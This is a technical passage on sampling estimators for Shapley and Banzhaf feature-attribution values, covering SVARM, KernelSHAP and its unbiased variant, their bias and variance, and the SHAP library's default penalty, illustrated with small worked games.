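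An alternative to sampling pairs is to average v(S) separately over the sampled coalitions with and without each feature, so that every v(S) counts for every feature. In 2023 Wang and Jia used this approach to estimate the Banzhaf value and called the principle maximum sample reuse.

The Banzhaf value can be estimated by repeatedly drawing a random subset, including each feature independently with probability 1/2, and evaluating v on it. Feature i's estimate is the mean of v over the draws that include i minus the mean over the draws that do not. In the three-feature game, the subsets with feature 1 have values 6, 15, 6 and 18, which average 11.25, and those without it have values 0, 3, 0 and 3, which average 1.5. Feature 1's Banzhaf value is the difference, 9.75.

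*One Sample Fits All* (Li and Yu, 2024) reports a guarantee that Wang and Jia proved. If the values of v lie between −1 and 1, on the order of (d/ε²) log(d/δ) evaluations bring the whole vector of estimates within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. Similar reasoning gives about d times as many evaluations when contributions are drawn separately, because each feature needs its own draws.

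### Why Shapley weights make reuse harder

Because the coin tosses are independent, whether a subset contains feature i does not affect which other features it contains. Subsets with and without i therefore have the same mixture of other features, which is the mixture the Banzhaf value requires.

The Shapley value needs a different mixture. In its weighted sum over subsets, a subset S of size s has weight 1/[C(d,s) s] for features in S and 1/[C(d,s) (d − s)] for features outside S. A sampling distribution that treats all features alike gives every subset of size s the same probability, which cannot be proportional to both weights at every size.

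An estimator can instead draw subsets from a single convenient distribution and multiply each v(S) by a correction, the weight it should have divided by the probability of drawing S. These corrections can be very large. With 24 features, one can estimate a feature's value by flipping a fair coin to decide whether to include each of the 23 others. The coins leave out all 23 about once in 8.4 million draws, but the Shapley value gives the feature's contribution to the empty set a weight of 1/24. The correction for such a draw is therefore 2²³/24, or about 350,000. Li and Yu, who print the factor with 2²⁴, found that these corrections caused sudden jumps in error in an experiment with 24 training images as the players.

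A better sampling distribution shrinks the corrections, but Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) point out in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that the corrected estimator's variance depends on the squares of the values v(S). They also note that these squares are generally much larger than the squared differences in value between neighbouring subsets. Adding 100 to every value in the worked game therefore raised this estimator's variance steeply.

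### SVARM

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, use two distributions instead of one. Their algorithm, SVARM, alternates between them. A "positive" draw has probability

P⁺(S) = 1 / [s C(d,s) H_d], with H_d = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d,

and updates the "with" average of every feature in S. A "negative" draw has s replaced by d − s, and updates the "without" average of every feature outside S. Among the subsets that update a given average, the probabilities are then exactly the Shapley weights, so v(S) needs no correction. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that no other pair of distributions has this property. The estimates are unbiased, and since each average divides by its own number of draws, a constant added to v cancels, as if the estimator had subtracted a crude approximation of v.

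Each draw updates a given feature with probability 1/H_d. With 100 features, H_d is about 5.2, so an average evaluation improves the estimates of about 19 features. A step of permutation sampling supplies one contribution. This is what reuse gains, and it appears in the variance bound:

variance of feature i's estimate ≤ 2H_d (σᵢ⁺² + σᵢ⁻²) / T,

where T is the number of evaluations after a start-up phase of 2d. The factor d − 1 of permutation sampling has become 2H_d, which grows only like the logarithm of d.

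The drawback lies in the bracketed terms, where σᵢ⁺² and σᵢ⁻² are the variances of v itself over the subsets with and without i, not of differences. Feature 3 of the small model shows the effect best. It contributes either 0 or 3, and its contributions have a variance of only 2. But the values of the subsets around it range from 0 to 18, depending mostly on features 1 and 2, so its σᵢ⁺² and σᵢ⁻² add up to 99.5. Summed over all three features, these variances total 192, compared with 36 for the contributions. With 100 evaluations, SVARM's total variance is about 7, ten times that of permutation sampling. Adding 100x₁ to the model raises both σ₂⁺² and σ₂⁻² by more than 2,500 but does not change the variance of permutation sampling.

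Whether reuse helps therefore depends on the game. By the two formulas, SVARM does better when σᵢ⁺² + σᵢ⁻² is less than (d − 1)/(2H_d) times σᵢ². That factor is about 2 for 14 features and about 9.5 for 100. Kolpaczki and colleagues call SVARM's logarithmic dependence on d a significant improvement on permutation sampling's linear dependence, which is true of the worst-case bounds. The linear bound, however, assumes that the variance of a contribution stays the same as features are added. In the monotone games described above, that variance falls at least as fast as 1/d on average, so permutation sampling does not get worse as d grows.

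### Reuse within each size

In the worked game, 98 of the 99.5 for feature 3 comes from mixing subsets of different sizes, because small and large subsets have different average values. Kolpaczki and colleagues' second algorithm, Stratified SVARM, removes this part by keeping a "with" average and a "without" average for every feature at every size. The differences between the two averages at each size combine into a Shapley value as in the weighted sum over subsets.

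Sorting subsets by size also removes the conflict between the two sets of weights. Subsets of the same size have equal weight within each average, so the program can draw them uniformly for both. It applies the Shapley weights only when it combines the averages, so it can sample sizes at any rates. Each evaluation of a subset S updates one average for every feature, using the "with" average at that size for features in S and the "without" average for the rest.

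The program computes the averages for the smallest and largest subset sizes exactly, using 2d + 1 evaluations of the subsets of size 1, d − 1 and d. It then ensures that every remaining average has at least one value, which takes on the order of d log d more evaluations. With 14 features, these two steps use 97 evaluations before the random phase, out of 16,384 subsets. The three-feature game is too small to need sampling. In the paper's experiments, plain SVARM rarely matched the stratified version.

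Even the stratified version of SVARM does not recover the advantage of evaluating each subset with and without a feature. Suppose a model has four features and no interactions, 10x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, again with every input equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. A single ordering gives the exact shares, 10, 1, 1 and 1. Stratified SVARM has to sample the six subsets of size 2. Those with feature 2 have the values 11, 2 and 2, and those without it have 11, 11 and 2. Feature 2's estimate therefore varies with how often feature 1 appears in the sampled subsets, although adding feature 2 to a subset always raises its value by exactly 1.

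## Sampling the least-squares problem: KernelSHAP and its unbiased version

Stratified SVARM has trouble with models without interactions, but they are the easiest case for a least-squares fit. If v is additive, some additive function matches every sampled value, and its coefficients are the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on the least-squares formula, is therefore exact for additive v. Covert and Lee designed a variant that gives up this exactness to make the estimates unbiased.

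### Solving a sampled problem

KernelSHAP replaces the sum over all subsets in the least-squares problem with a sum over a random sample:

1. Evaluate v(empty) and v(N).
2. Draw n subsets with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. This amounts to picking a size s with probability proportional to 1/[s(d − s)] and then a random subset of that size.
3. Evaluate v on every drawn subset.
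4. Among all shares that add up to v(N) − v(empty), find those with the smallest sum of squared gaps over the draws.

With ten features, about 39% of the draws have size 1 or 9, and 7% have size 5. The fit in step 4 uses no weights, because the kernel already determines how often each subset appears in the sample.

To write the solution as a formula, represent each draw by a column z that has a 1 for every feature in the subset and a 0 for the others. Let Â be the average of zzᵀ over the draws, and b̂ the average of z[v(S) − v(empty)]. An entry of Â is then the fraction of draws that contain both features i and j. The Lagrangian method that solved the full problem gives

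φ̂ = Â⁻¹ { b̂ − 1 × [1ᵀÂ⁻¹b̂ − v(N) + v(empty)] / (1ᵀÂ⁻¹1) },

where 1 is a column of ones. The subtracted term makes the shares add up to the right total.

Suppose the program draws {1}, {2} and {1, 2} in the three-feature game, with values 6, 3 and 15. None of these subsets contains feature 3, so the third row of Â is zero and Â has no inverse. The formula fails, but the least-squares problem still has a unique solution. Substituting φ₃ = 18 − φ₁ − φ₂ leaves two unknowns and the objective

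(6 − φ₁)² + (3 − φ₂)² + (15 − φ₁ − φ₂)².

At the minimum, 2φ₁ + φ₂ = 21 and φ₁ + 2φ₂ = 18, so KernelSHAP returns (8, 5, 5). The Shapley values are (10, 7, 1), so the squared error is 4 + 4 + 16 = 24.

### Keeping the exact matrix

Â estimates a matrix A, the average of zzᵀ under the sampling distribution. A does not depend on v, so Covert and Lee saw no need to estimate it. Its diagonal entries are 1/2, because a subset and its complement are equally likely. Covert and Lee express the off-diagonal entries as a ratio of two sums and compute it numerically, but the ratio simplifies to

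½ (1 − 1/H_{d−1}), with H_{d−1} = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1).

With three features this is 1/6, since {1, 2} is the only one of the six subsets that contains both features 1 and 2.

Unbiased KernelSHAP uses the same draws but estimates only the part that depends on v:

b̄ = average of z v(S) − v(empty)/2,

where the last term goes to every feature. It then puts A and b̄ into the formula above in place of Â and b̂. Because all the off-diagonal entries of A are equal, the matrix algebra collapses as it did for the full problem:

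φ̄ᵢ = 2H_{d−1} (b̄ᵢ − average of the b̄'s) + [v(N) − v(empty)]/d.

For the draws {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, b̄ is (21/3, 18/3, 0) = (7, 6, 0), its entries average 13/3, and 2H₂ = 3. The estimate is (14, 11, −7), which also adds up to 18, but its squared error is 16 + 16 + 64 = 96, four times KernelSHAP's.

This estimator is unbiased because the average of b̄ over all possible samples is exactly b, and the formula only multiplies b̄ by constants and adds a constant. KernelSHAP multiplies b̂ by the inverse of a matrix that comes from the same draws, so its estimate is a ratio of two random quantities, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, suggest that these correlated ratios are why KernelSHAP went so long without a proof of its accuracy. They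 removed the constraint by a change of variables and proved error bounds for finite samples.

In their framework, KernelSHAP solves a regression on a random selection of rows, while the unbiased version approximates the product of a known matrix and an unknown vector. Apart from evaluating v, the regression takes about nd² operations and the product takes about nd. With 100 features and 2,248 draws, that is about 22 million operations for the regression and 225,000 for the product. This difference rarely matters when each evaluation of v requires running a model.

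### Where the extra error comes from

Feature 3 is in half of all draws on average, but in none of the three in the example, so b̄₃ is zero. With the exact matrix, that zero has the same effect as evidence that subsets containing feature 3 have low values, and it pushes the feature's share down to −7. The sampled matrix has a matching zero, so in the regression feature 3's absence from the draws carries no information about its value.

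Both estimators are linear in v, so we can split v into its best additive fit (with coefficients 10, 7 and 1) and the residual, and look at the error from each part.

| Part of v | Values on {1}, {2}, {1, 2} | KernelSHAP's error | Unbiased KernelSHAP's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive fit | 10, 7, 17 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 6, −12 |
| Gaps | −4, −4, −2 | −2, −2, 4 | −2, −2, 4 |
| Total | 6, 3, 15 | −2, −2, 4 | 4, 4, −8 |

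The regression fits the additive part exactly, so all its error comes from the gaps. Mayer and Wüthrich state that, in general, KernelSHAP is exact for an additive v as soon as the draws determine a unique solution, which takes at least d − 1 subsets. Unbiased KernelSHAP lacks this property. If the model were 10x₁ + 7x₂ + x₃, the same three draws would give (16, 13, −11).

The two estimators make the same error on the gaps in this sample by coincidence, but in large samples their errors on the gaps are nearly equal. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, prove that KernelSHAP's error is the error that unbiased KernelSHAP would make on the gaps alone, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than that error as the sample grows.

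In the three-feature game, one draw of unbiased KernelSHAP has a total variance of 273. The same calculation on the gaps gives 35, 35 and 17 for the three features, or 87 in total. With n draws, the total variance is therefore 273/n for the unbiased version and about 87/n for KernelSHAP. Permutation sampling has a total variance of 72/n with the same number of evaluations, which is slightly lower than KernelSHAP's in this small game.

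### Two ways the comparison can turn out differently

The additive fit does not always help. In the model 18x₁x₂x₃, v is zero on every subset except N, and each Shapley value is 6. Every b̄ is then zero, so unbiased KernelSHAP returns (6, 6, 6) whichever subsets it draws. KernelSHAP returns (0, 0, 18) for the draws {1}, {2} and {1, 2}, and its total variance is about 540/n. The best additive function approximates this game worse than the constant zero does. Few real models behave this way, but the example shows that KernelSHAP does not always have the lower variance.

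KernelSHAP fits the additive part exactly, but it can still give inexact shares to features without interactions, whereas permutation sampling gives them exact shares. If the small model has a fourth feature that always contributes 5, KernelSHAP with the draws {1}, {2} and {3} gives the four features shares of 6, 3, 0 and 14, because the constraint shifts the other three features' errors onto the fourth. This also happens in larger samples. Mayer and Wüthrich built a game with five features in which features 1 and 2 interact only with each other. With 100 draws and their complements, KernelSHAP gave feature 1 a share of −0.859 instead of −0.815, while permutation sampling gave the exact value from one ordering and its reverse.

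### Is KernelSHAP biased?

In 2021, Covert and Lee proved that both estimators converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but they could not prove whether KernelSHAP is unbiased at any finite sample size. Mayer and Wüthrich showed that it is not. However many subsets are drawn, there is some chance that they do not determine a unique solution, for instance because every draw is the same subset. The estimate is undefined in such cases, so its average over all possible samples is undefined too.

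This objection to the word "unbiased" is fair, but it matters little in practice once the sample is reasonably large. In the three-feature game, the solution fails to be unique only if all the draws come from one subset and its complement. This happens with probability 1/3 for two draws and 1/19,683 for ten.

Among samples with a unique solution, KernelSHAP is unbiased in the three-feature game, because a symmetry makes the errors cancel. Four features are enough to break the symmetry. If we add a fourth feature that the small model ignores, the Shapley values are 10, 7, 1 and 0, and KernelSHAP needs at least three draws. The average estimate over all three-draw samples with a unique solution, weighted by their probabilities, is 10 + 1/140, 7 + 1/140, 1 + 1/140 and −3/140. KernelSHAP is therefore biased, but its squared bias is 0.0006 even at this smallest possible sample size. A single sample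 can be much further off. For example, drawing {1}, {2} and {3} gives estimates of 6, 3, 0 and 9, with a squared error of 114.

Liu and colleagues' result explains why KernelSHAP's bias stays small. The main part of the error averages to zero, so any bias comes from the remainder. For games with bounded values, they show that the remainder's mean square is at most of order d² log⁴ d / n² in large samples. The squared bias cannot exceed this mean square, so it falls at least as fast as 1/n², while the variance falls only as 1/n. Their proof covers a version of KernelSHAP with a small penalty that guarantees a unique solution for every sample.

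### The census experiment

Covert and Lee measured bias and variance on a prediction from a model of census income data. They ran each estimator 250 times and compared the results with reference values from a run long enough to converge. Nearly all the error in both estimators was variance. KernelSHAP had close to zero bias and clearly lower variance than the unbiased version, so they recommended it despite the lack of theory.

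One prediction could be a special case, so they repeated the measurement on 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 100 runs of 256 draws for each prediction. The averages were:

| Dataset | Unbiased: squared bias | Unbiased: variance | KernelSHAP: squared bias | KernelSHAP: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0002 | 0.0208 | 0.0000 | 0.0007 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.0000 | 0.0006 |
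| German credit | 0.0026 | 0.2561 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 |

The unbiased estimator appears to have more bias than KernelSHAP, which is impossible. Covert and Lee attribute this to estimation error, and the numbers support their explanation. The average of 100 runs still has a hundredth of the variance of one run, and a hundredth of 0.2561 is 0.0026. KernelSHAP's entries of 0.0000 are rounded and could be as large as 0.00005, which is a quarter of the variance on the German credit data. The table therefore shows that the bias is small but doesn't give its exact size.

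KernelSHAP's variance is lower by a factor of about 30 on the census data, 21 on the bank data and 1,300 on the credit data. The last factor is probably so large because of the average level of the predictions. Unbiased KernelSHAP subtracts v(empty)/2 once, after averaging, whereas KernelSHAP subtracts v(empty) from every sampled value. If 100 is added to every value in the three-feature game, the draws {1}, {2} and {1, 2} still give (8, 5, 5) with KernelSHAP, but unbiased KernelSHAP now returns about (80.7, 77.7, −140.3).

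In general, if v had the same value c on every subset, all the Shapley values would be zero, but unbiased KernelSHAP would have a total variance of

2H_{d−1} (d − 1) c² / n.

The German credit data have 20 features, and 70% of the applicants are good risks. If the model predicts the probability of a good risk, its output stays near 0.7 for most subsets. With c = 0.7 and 256 draws, the formula gives 0.258, almost the same as the 0.2561 that Covert and Lee measured. Nearly all of the unbiased estimator's variance on this dataset could therefore come from a constant that doesn't affect the Shapley values. Subtracting v(empty) from each sampled value would remove most of that variance and leave the estimator unbiased.

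The ranking of the two estimators can also change in other settings. When Covert and Lee tested them on SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a model's loss over a whole dataset, the unbiased version was slightly faster if they drew subsets in complementary pairs. But Witter and colleagues concluded in 2025 that attempts to remove the bias of regression-based estimators had generally led to much higher variance.

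### Error bars

The original KernelSHAP did not indicate how uncertain its explanations were. Uncertainty is simple to estimate for the unbiased version because the estimate is an average of independent terms. The program keeps a running covariance of z v(S), converts it to a covariance for the shares, and divides by n.

KernelSHAP had no such formula in 2021. Covert and Lee found in experiments that its variance also fell as 1/n, and used this to estimate the variance without a formula. Their method solves the least-squares problem separately on batches of m draws, computes the covariance of the batch solutions, and multiplies it by m/n.

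Mayer and Wüthrich have since proved the 1/n rate. If v is not additive, KernelSHAP's error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance G⁻¹KG⁻¹. To define G and K, eliminate the last share with the constraint, as in the worked example, and let x be the column of the remaining d − 1 differences zᵢ − z_d. G is the average of xxᵀ under the sampling distribution, and K is the average of xxᵀ times the squared gap. In the three-feature game,

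G = [2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3] and K = [46/6, 5/6; 5/6, 46/6],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The resulting covariance has 35 on the diagonal and −26.5 elsewhere. The variances of features 1 and 2 are therefore 35, and the variance of feature 3, whose share is 18 minus the other two, is 35 + 35 − 53 = 17. These are the same values as in the calculation from the gaps.

To check the variance formula, Mayer and Wüthrich used a game with four features and the value function exp(−0.5z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.8z₃ − 0.2z₄) − 1, for which they could compute the exact Shapley values. They ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536, using only samples with a unique solution. The standard deviations fell in proportion to 1/√n and agreed closely with the formula, even at 256 draws. This is an easy test, because there are only 14 subsets to sample and each appears many times in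 256 draws. Mayer and Wüthrich also report negligible bias. However, their printed formula for bias averages absolute errors, which would be positive from random variation alone, so the experiment is better evidence for the variance formula than for the absence of bias.

Covert and Lee also used the covariance to decide when to stop. Their rule ends the sampling when the largest standard deviation among the shares falls below a fraction t of the difference between the largest and smallest share. Because the variance falls as 1/n, a program can also forecast the number of draws it will need:

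(1/t²) × (largest variance of one draw) / (largest share − smallest share)².

In the three-feature game the shares range from 1 to 10. With t = 0.01, KernelSHAP needs 35/81 × 10,000, or about 4,300 draws, and the unbiased version needs about 17,300. Thousands of draws are wasteful when there are only six subsets, but an estimator that samples with replacement keeps repeating them. On real data, Covert and Lee compared the forecast number of draws with the actual number over 250 runs. Early forecasts tended to be too high but became more accurate as sampling continued.

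### The penalty in the SHAP library

The SHAP library, the most widely used implementation of KernelSHAP, does not always compute the estimator described here. It offers an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the absolute shares to the least-squares objective and so sets small shares to exactly zero. According to its documentation, the penalty is meant for feature selection, and the procedure is based on the debiased lasso, which corrects the shrinkage that the penalty causes in the remaining coefficients.

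The library's old default applied a penalty only if it had evaluated less than 20% of all subsets, and chose the penalty's strength with the Akaike information criterion, a standard rule for trading off fit against the number of coefficients. Version 0.47.0 changed the default to selecting the ten most important features. The default number of evaluations is 2d + 2,048, so a model of the census data with 12 features uses 2,072 evaluations, about half of the 4,096 subsets. The old default would have applied no penalty here. The new one gives two features a share of zero and divides the whole total among the other ten.

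If more than ten features have nonzero Shapley values, the resulting bias does not disappear as the sample grows. A benchmark that uses the library's default settings may therefore measure the effect of the penalty as well as KernelSHAP's sampling error.

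## Whether one linear formula covers all the estimators

Apart from the penalty in the SHAP library, every method so far multiplies sampled values of v by weights and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues turned this pattern into a general claim. In their view, sampling estimators of Shapley values all have the form

φ = Tφ̃ + b, where φ̃ᵢ = average over the draws of aᵢ(S) v(S).

Each draw is a single subset S. The coefficient aᵢ(S) depends on the subset and the feature, T is a d-by-d matrix, and b is a column of d numbers. The sampling probabilities, the coefficients, T and b together specify an estimator.

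### The table of estimators

Zhang and colleagues specify the formula's terms for three estimators. One is the target for their method, SimSHAP, a neural network that learns to predict Shapley values in a single pass. They use "semivalue" in a narrower sense, to mean the marginal-contribution formula.

| Row | Probability of S | aᵢ(S) | T | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semivalue | 1/[C(d,s) s] if S contains i, 1/[C(d,s) (d − s)] if not | 1 if S contains i, −1 if not | I | 0 |
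| Least squares | 1/[γ C(d,s) s (d − s)] | 1 if S contains i, 0 if not | γ(dI − J) | [v(N) − v(empty)]/d |
| SimSHAP | 1/[γ C(d,s) s (d − s)] | γ(d − s) if S contains i, −γs if not | I | [v(N) − v(empty)]/d |

The semivalue row draws from all subsets, while the other two leave out the empty set and N. The constant γ makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it equals 2H_{d−1}/d, which is 1 with three features. Zhang and colleagues also use the letter γ for the total weight of the Shapley kernel, which is d − 1 times as large. Using this larger value in the SimSHAP row would give feature 1 of the worked game a share of 14 on average, instead of 10.

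With the right γ, all three rows have the correct average. For feature 1, the semivalue row gives

6/3 + 15/6 + 6/6 + 18/3 − 0/3 − 3/6 − 0/6 − 3/3 = 10.

In the least-squares row, φ̃ averages (4.5, 3.5, 1.5), which sums to 9.5. Multiplying by 3I − J and adding 6 gives 13.5 − 9.5 + 6 = 10 for feature 1, and 7 and 1 for features 2 and 3. The SimSHAP row uses the closed form's weighted sum over subsets, so it also gives feature 1 a share of 10.

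### Two rows, one estimator

The least-squares and SimSHAP rows agree on every sample as well as on average. For a single draw S, φ̃ is v(S) for each feature in S and 0 for the rest. Multiplying φ̃ by γ(dI − J) gives γ(d − s) v(S) for features in S and −γs v(S) for the rest, which are the SimSHAP terms.

For the draws {1}, {2} and {1, 2} used earlier, with values 6, 3 and 15, the SimSHAP coefficients give (12, −6, −6), (−3, 6, −3) and (15, 15, −30). Their average is (8, 5, −13), and adding 6 to each entry gives (14, 11, −7). Unbiased KernelSHAP gave the same result for these draws, because γd = 2H_{d−1} makes the least-squares row identical to unbiased KernelSHAP's simplified formula. Zhang and colleagues present unbiased KernelSHAP as a separate estimator in an appendix, using Covert and Lee's form with a matrix inverse.

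The two rows had to coincide because only one choice of gᵢ(S) makes this kind of estimator unbiased. Suppose an estimator averages gᵢ(S) v(S) over independent draws and handles v(N) and v(empty) separately. To be right on average for every game, the probability of S times gᵢ(S) must equal the coefficient of v(S) in the Shapley formula's weighted sum, so gᵢ(S) must be that coefficient divided by the probability. Liu and colleagues point out this uniqueness and identify the result as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator from survey statistics. Zhang and colleagues' formula therefore contains only one unbiased estimator for each set of sampling probabilities, though different choices of T and a can produce it.

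Zhang and colleagues make a similar claim about networks that learn to predict Shapley values. An earlier one, FastSHAP, trains on the least-squares objective directly. They show that this amounts to fitting the unconstrained least-squares solution, with the error e of a prediction measured as

[(d − 1)/d] × (sum of eᵢ²) + B × (sum of eᵢ)²,

where B is a constant. SimSHAP drops the second term. In the worked game, FastSHAP's objective aims at (7.8, 4.8, −1.2), and a correction then adds 2.2 to each share. For two vectors with the same total, the second term is zero and the two error measures differ only by a constant factor. This may be part of the reason why Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of error measure made little difference.

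### A marginal contribution needs a pair

The probabilities in the semivalue row add up to 2, so they need a correction before a program can sample from them. For feature 1, the probabilities of the subsets that contain it are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1, and those of the subsets without it also add up to 1. This happens for any number of features, because each group has a complete set of Shapley weights.

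Halving the probabilities and doubling the coefficients solves the problem. One draw for feature 1 then returns 2v(S) or −2v(S), with a mean of 10 and a variance of 236. Averaging two independent draws lowers the variance to 118, compared with 17 for a marginal contribution, which also takes two evaluations of v.

| Two evaluations for feature 1 | Variance | Variance after adding 100 to v |
|---|---|---|
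| Two independent draws from the corrected semivalue row | 118 | 22,718 |
| One subset with feature 1 and one without, drawn independently | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| The same subset with and without feature 1 | 17 | 17 |

Two independent draws often both contain feature 1 or both lack it, and then the added constant does not cancel. Drawing one coalition with feature 1 and one without it makes the constant cancel. Using the same other features in both evaluations reduces the variance by a further 16.5, because v(S with 1) and v(S) tend to be high together.

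Zhang and colleagues correctly note that when the draws are independent, the variance of φ̃ᵢ is the variance of aᵢ(S) v(S) divided by the number of draws. But the marginal-contribution estimator they use to introduce the semivalue does not draw its subsets independently. It has the same mean as their semivalue row and a much smaller variance. They also note that the row is poorly suited to graphics processors because its probabilities differ from feature to feature. Permutation sampling avoids this problem, also by evaluating related subsets.

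Liu and colleagues repair the formula by letting each draw return a bundle of subsets, which may be a pair or a whole ordering, and giving each subset in it a weight. The estimator is unbiased if each subset's weight, averaged over all possible bundles, equals its coefficient in the Shapley formula. For given sampling probabilities, more than one set of weights can meet this condition, whereas drawing one subset at a time allows only one.

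Sampling orderings of the three features shows how much the choice matters. A random ordering passes through one subset of each size, and all subsets of a given size are equally likely. We could therefore weight each subset separately, multiplying its Shapley coefficient by the number of subsets of its size. For feature 1, this puts a weight of 1 on {1}, 1/2 on {1, 2} or {1, 3}, −1/2 on {2} or {3}, −1 on {2, 3} and 1/3 on N. The order 1, 2, 3 then gives 6 + 7.5 + 6 = 19.5, and the order 2, 3, 1 gives −1.5 − 3 + 6 = 1.5. The six orders still average 10, but the variance is 40.25, compared with 17 for marginal contributions from the same evaluations.

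### KernelSHAP's weights depend on the other draws

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the closed form that the least-squares value is "essentially another form of direct sampling" and does not result from minimising a loss. This is true of their least-squares row, where T is a fixed matrix. But KernelSHAP minimises a loss on the draws and inverts a matrix computed from them.

The weights that each estimator puts on the values of v make the difference visible. Consider feature 1's share for two samples that differ in one subset:

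| Draws | Estimator | Weight on v(1) | Weight on v(2) | Weight on the third draw | Weight on v(N) | Feature 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {1, 2} | KernelSHAP | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 8 |
| {1}, {2}, {1, 2} | Unbiased KernelSHAP | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 14 |
| {1}, {2}, {1, 3} | KernelSHAP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| {1}, {2}, {1, 3} | Unbiased KernelSHAP | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 11 |

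Unbiased KernelSHAP gives v(1) the same weight in both samples. In KernelSHAP, the weight on v(1) rises from 2/3 to 1 when {1, 3} replaces {1, 2}, although the subset {1} and its value stay the same. No fixed T and a can reproduce this change in weight. This difference between the two estimators explains the large gap in variance that Covert and Lee measured.

### Linear once the subsets are drawn

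A weaker version of the claim does survive. For most estimators,

φ̂ᵢ = sum over the evaluated subsets of Wᵢ(S) v(S),

where the weights Wᵢ(S) may depend on the whole list of evaluated subsets but not on any value of v. For marginal contributions and orderings, the weights are simple fractions of the number of draws. SVARM, its stratified version and the Banzhaf estimator of Wang and Jia divide by the number of draws in each group, so their weights depend on counts. KernelSHAP's weights come from a matrix inverse.

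The linear form is general enough to include estimators that behave very differently, but it is still useful. Someone who knows the draws can compute the weights without running the model, then use the weights to identify which games the estimator gets exactly right.

- If feature i's weights on all evaluated subsets, including the empty set, add up to zero, a constant added to v cancels.
- If in addition the weights on the subsets that contain feature j add up to 1 when j is i, and to 0 for every other j, the estimate is exact for any additive v.

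KernelSHAP passes both tests whenever the draws determine a unique solution. In the first sample of the table, its weights on subsets containing feature 1 add up to 2/3 + 1/3 + 0 = 1. Its weights on subsets containing feature 2 add up to 0, as do those on subsets containing feature 3. Sampling orderings also passes both tests. Stratified SVARM passes the test for constants once each of its averages has a value, but it can fail the test for additive games.

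Unbiased KernelSHAP can fail both conditions. In one sample, its weights on the subsets containing features 1, 2 and 3 add up to 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3, respectively, and all its weights, including −1/3 on the empty set, add up to 2/3. These sums explain its errors on the additive model 10x₁ + 7x₂ + x₃ and when 100 is added to v. Averaged over all possible samples, the sums are correct, so the estimator is unbiased.

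Linearity also saves work when a model has several outputs. A classifier with ten classes defines ten games on the same features. Each model run on a feature subset yields all ten values, so a program can compute the weights once and apply them to ten columns of outputs.

### Estimators that are not linear

Three kinds of estimator fall outside even the weaker form, because the values of v influence the weights or the choice of subsets.

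With an L1 penalty, like the one in the SHAP library, the values determine which features get a share of zero. Suppose an estimator solves the full least-squares problem, keeps the two features with the largest shares and divides the total between them in a second fit. For the model 10x₁ + 7x₂ + x₃ it returns (10.5, 7.5, 0), and for x₁ + 7x₂ + 12x₃ it returns (0, 7.5, 12.5). A linear estimator would give the sum of the two models the sum of these shares, (10.5, 15, 12.5). But in the combined model, 11x₁ + 14x₂ + 13x₃, feature 1 has the smallest share, so the estimator returns (0, 19.5, 18.5).

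Tree surrogates also break linearity. Witter and colleagues fit a surrogate to the sampled values, compute its Shapley values exactly, and use the draws to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between the true values and the surrogate's predictions. With an ordinary linear regression as the surrogate, every step is linear in the sampled values. Each leaf of a decision tree predicts an average of sampled values, which would be linear if the splits were fixed in advance, but the fitting algorithm uses the sampled values to choose the splits.

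Some estimators use the values to choose what to sample. Liu and colleagues' EASE uses 20% of its budget in their experiments on a pilot sample, then samples more often the kinds of subset for which its surrogate's errors would most distort the Shapley values. This type of estimator divides by the sampling probabilities, so its weights depend on the pilot values. Liu and colleagues also describe ShaplEIG, which updates a statistical model of v after each evaluation and picks the next subset based on how much information it should add about the Shapley values. Covert and Lee's stopping rule is a mild case, because the estimate is linear for a given set of draws but the values determine how many draws there are.

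Linearity and unbiasedness are separate properties. KernelSHAP is linear given the draws but slightly biased. Witter and colleagues' estimator with a tree surrogate is not linear, but it is unbiased if each surrogate is fitted on one part of the draws and corrected with another, which is called cross-fitting. The correction is then right on average whatever the tree's shape.

### SHAP-IQ, OFA and unbiased KernelSHAP

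The general formula covers less than Zhang and colleagues claim, but several estimators with different names are nearly the same sum. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and Muschalik, 2023) estimates interactions of any order, with the Shapley value as the order-one case. The paper reported that this case corresponds to unbiased KernelSHAP but is much simpler to calculate. Li and Yu built OFA ("one-for-all") to estimate every semivalue from one set of draws.

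In 2026 Li and colleagues brought these methods under one expression:

φ̂ᵢ = average over the draws of [v(S) − f(s)] zᵢ(S) + [v(N) − v(empty)]/d.

Here zᵢ(S) is 1/(s q_s) if S contains i and −1/[(d − s) q_s] if not, where q_s is the probability of drawing size s. The function f is a shift that depends only on subset size. It does not affect the average, because the weights zᵢ(S) for subsets with and without feature i cancel at every size.

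| Estimator | Shift f(s) | q_s proportional to | Draws of size 1 or 9, with ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 0 | 1/[s(d − s)] | 39% |
| SHAP-IQ, order one | v(empty) | 1/[s(d − s)] | 39% |
| OFA, linear-space form | 0 | 1/√[s(d − s)] | 30% |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, equal chance for every size | s [v(N) − v(empty)]/d | 1 | 22% |

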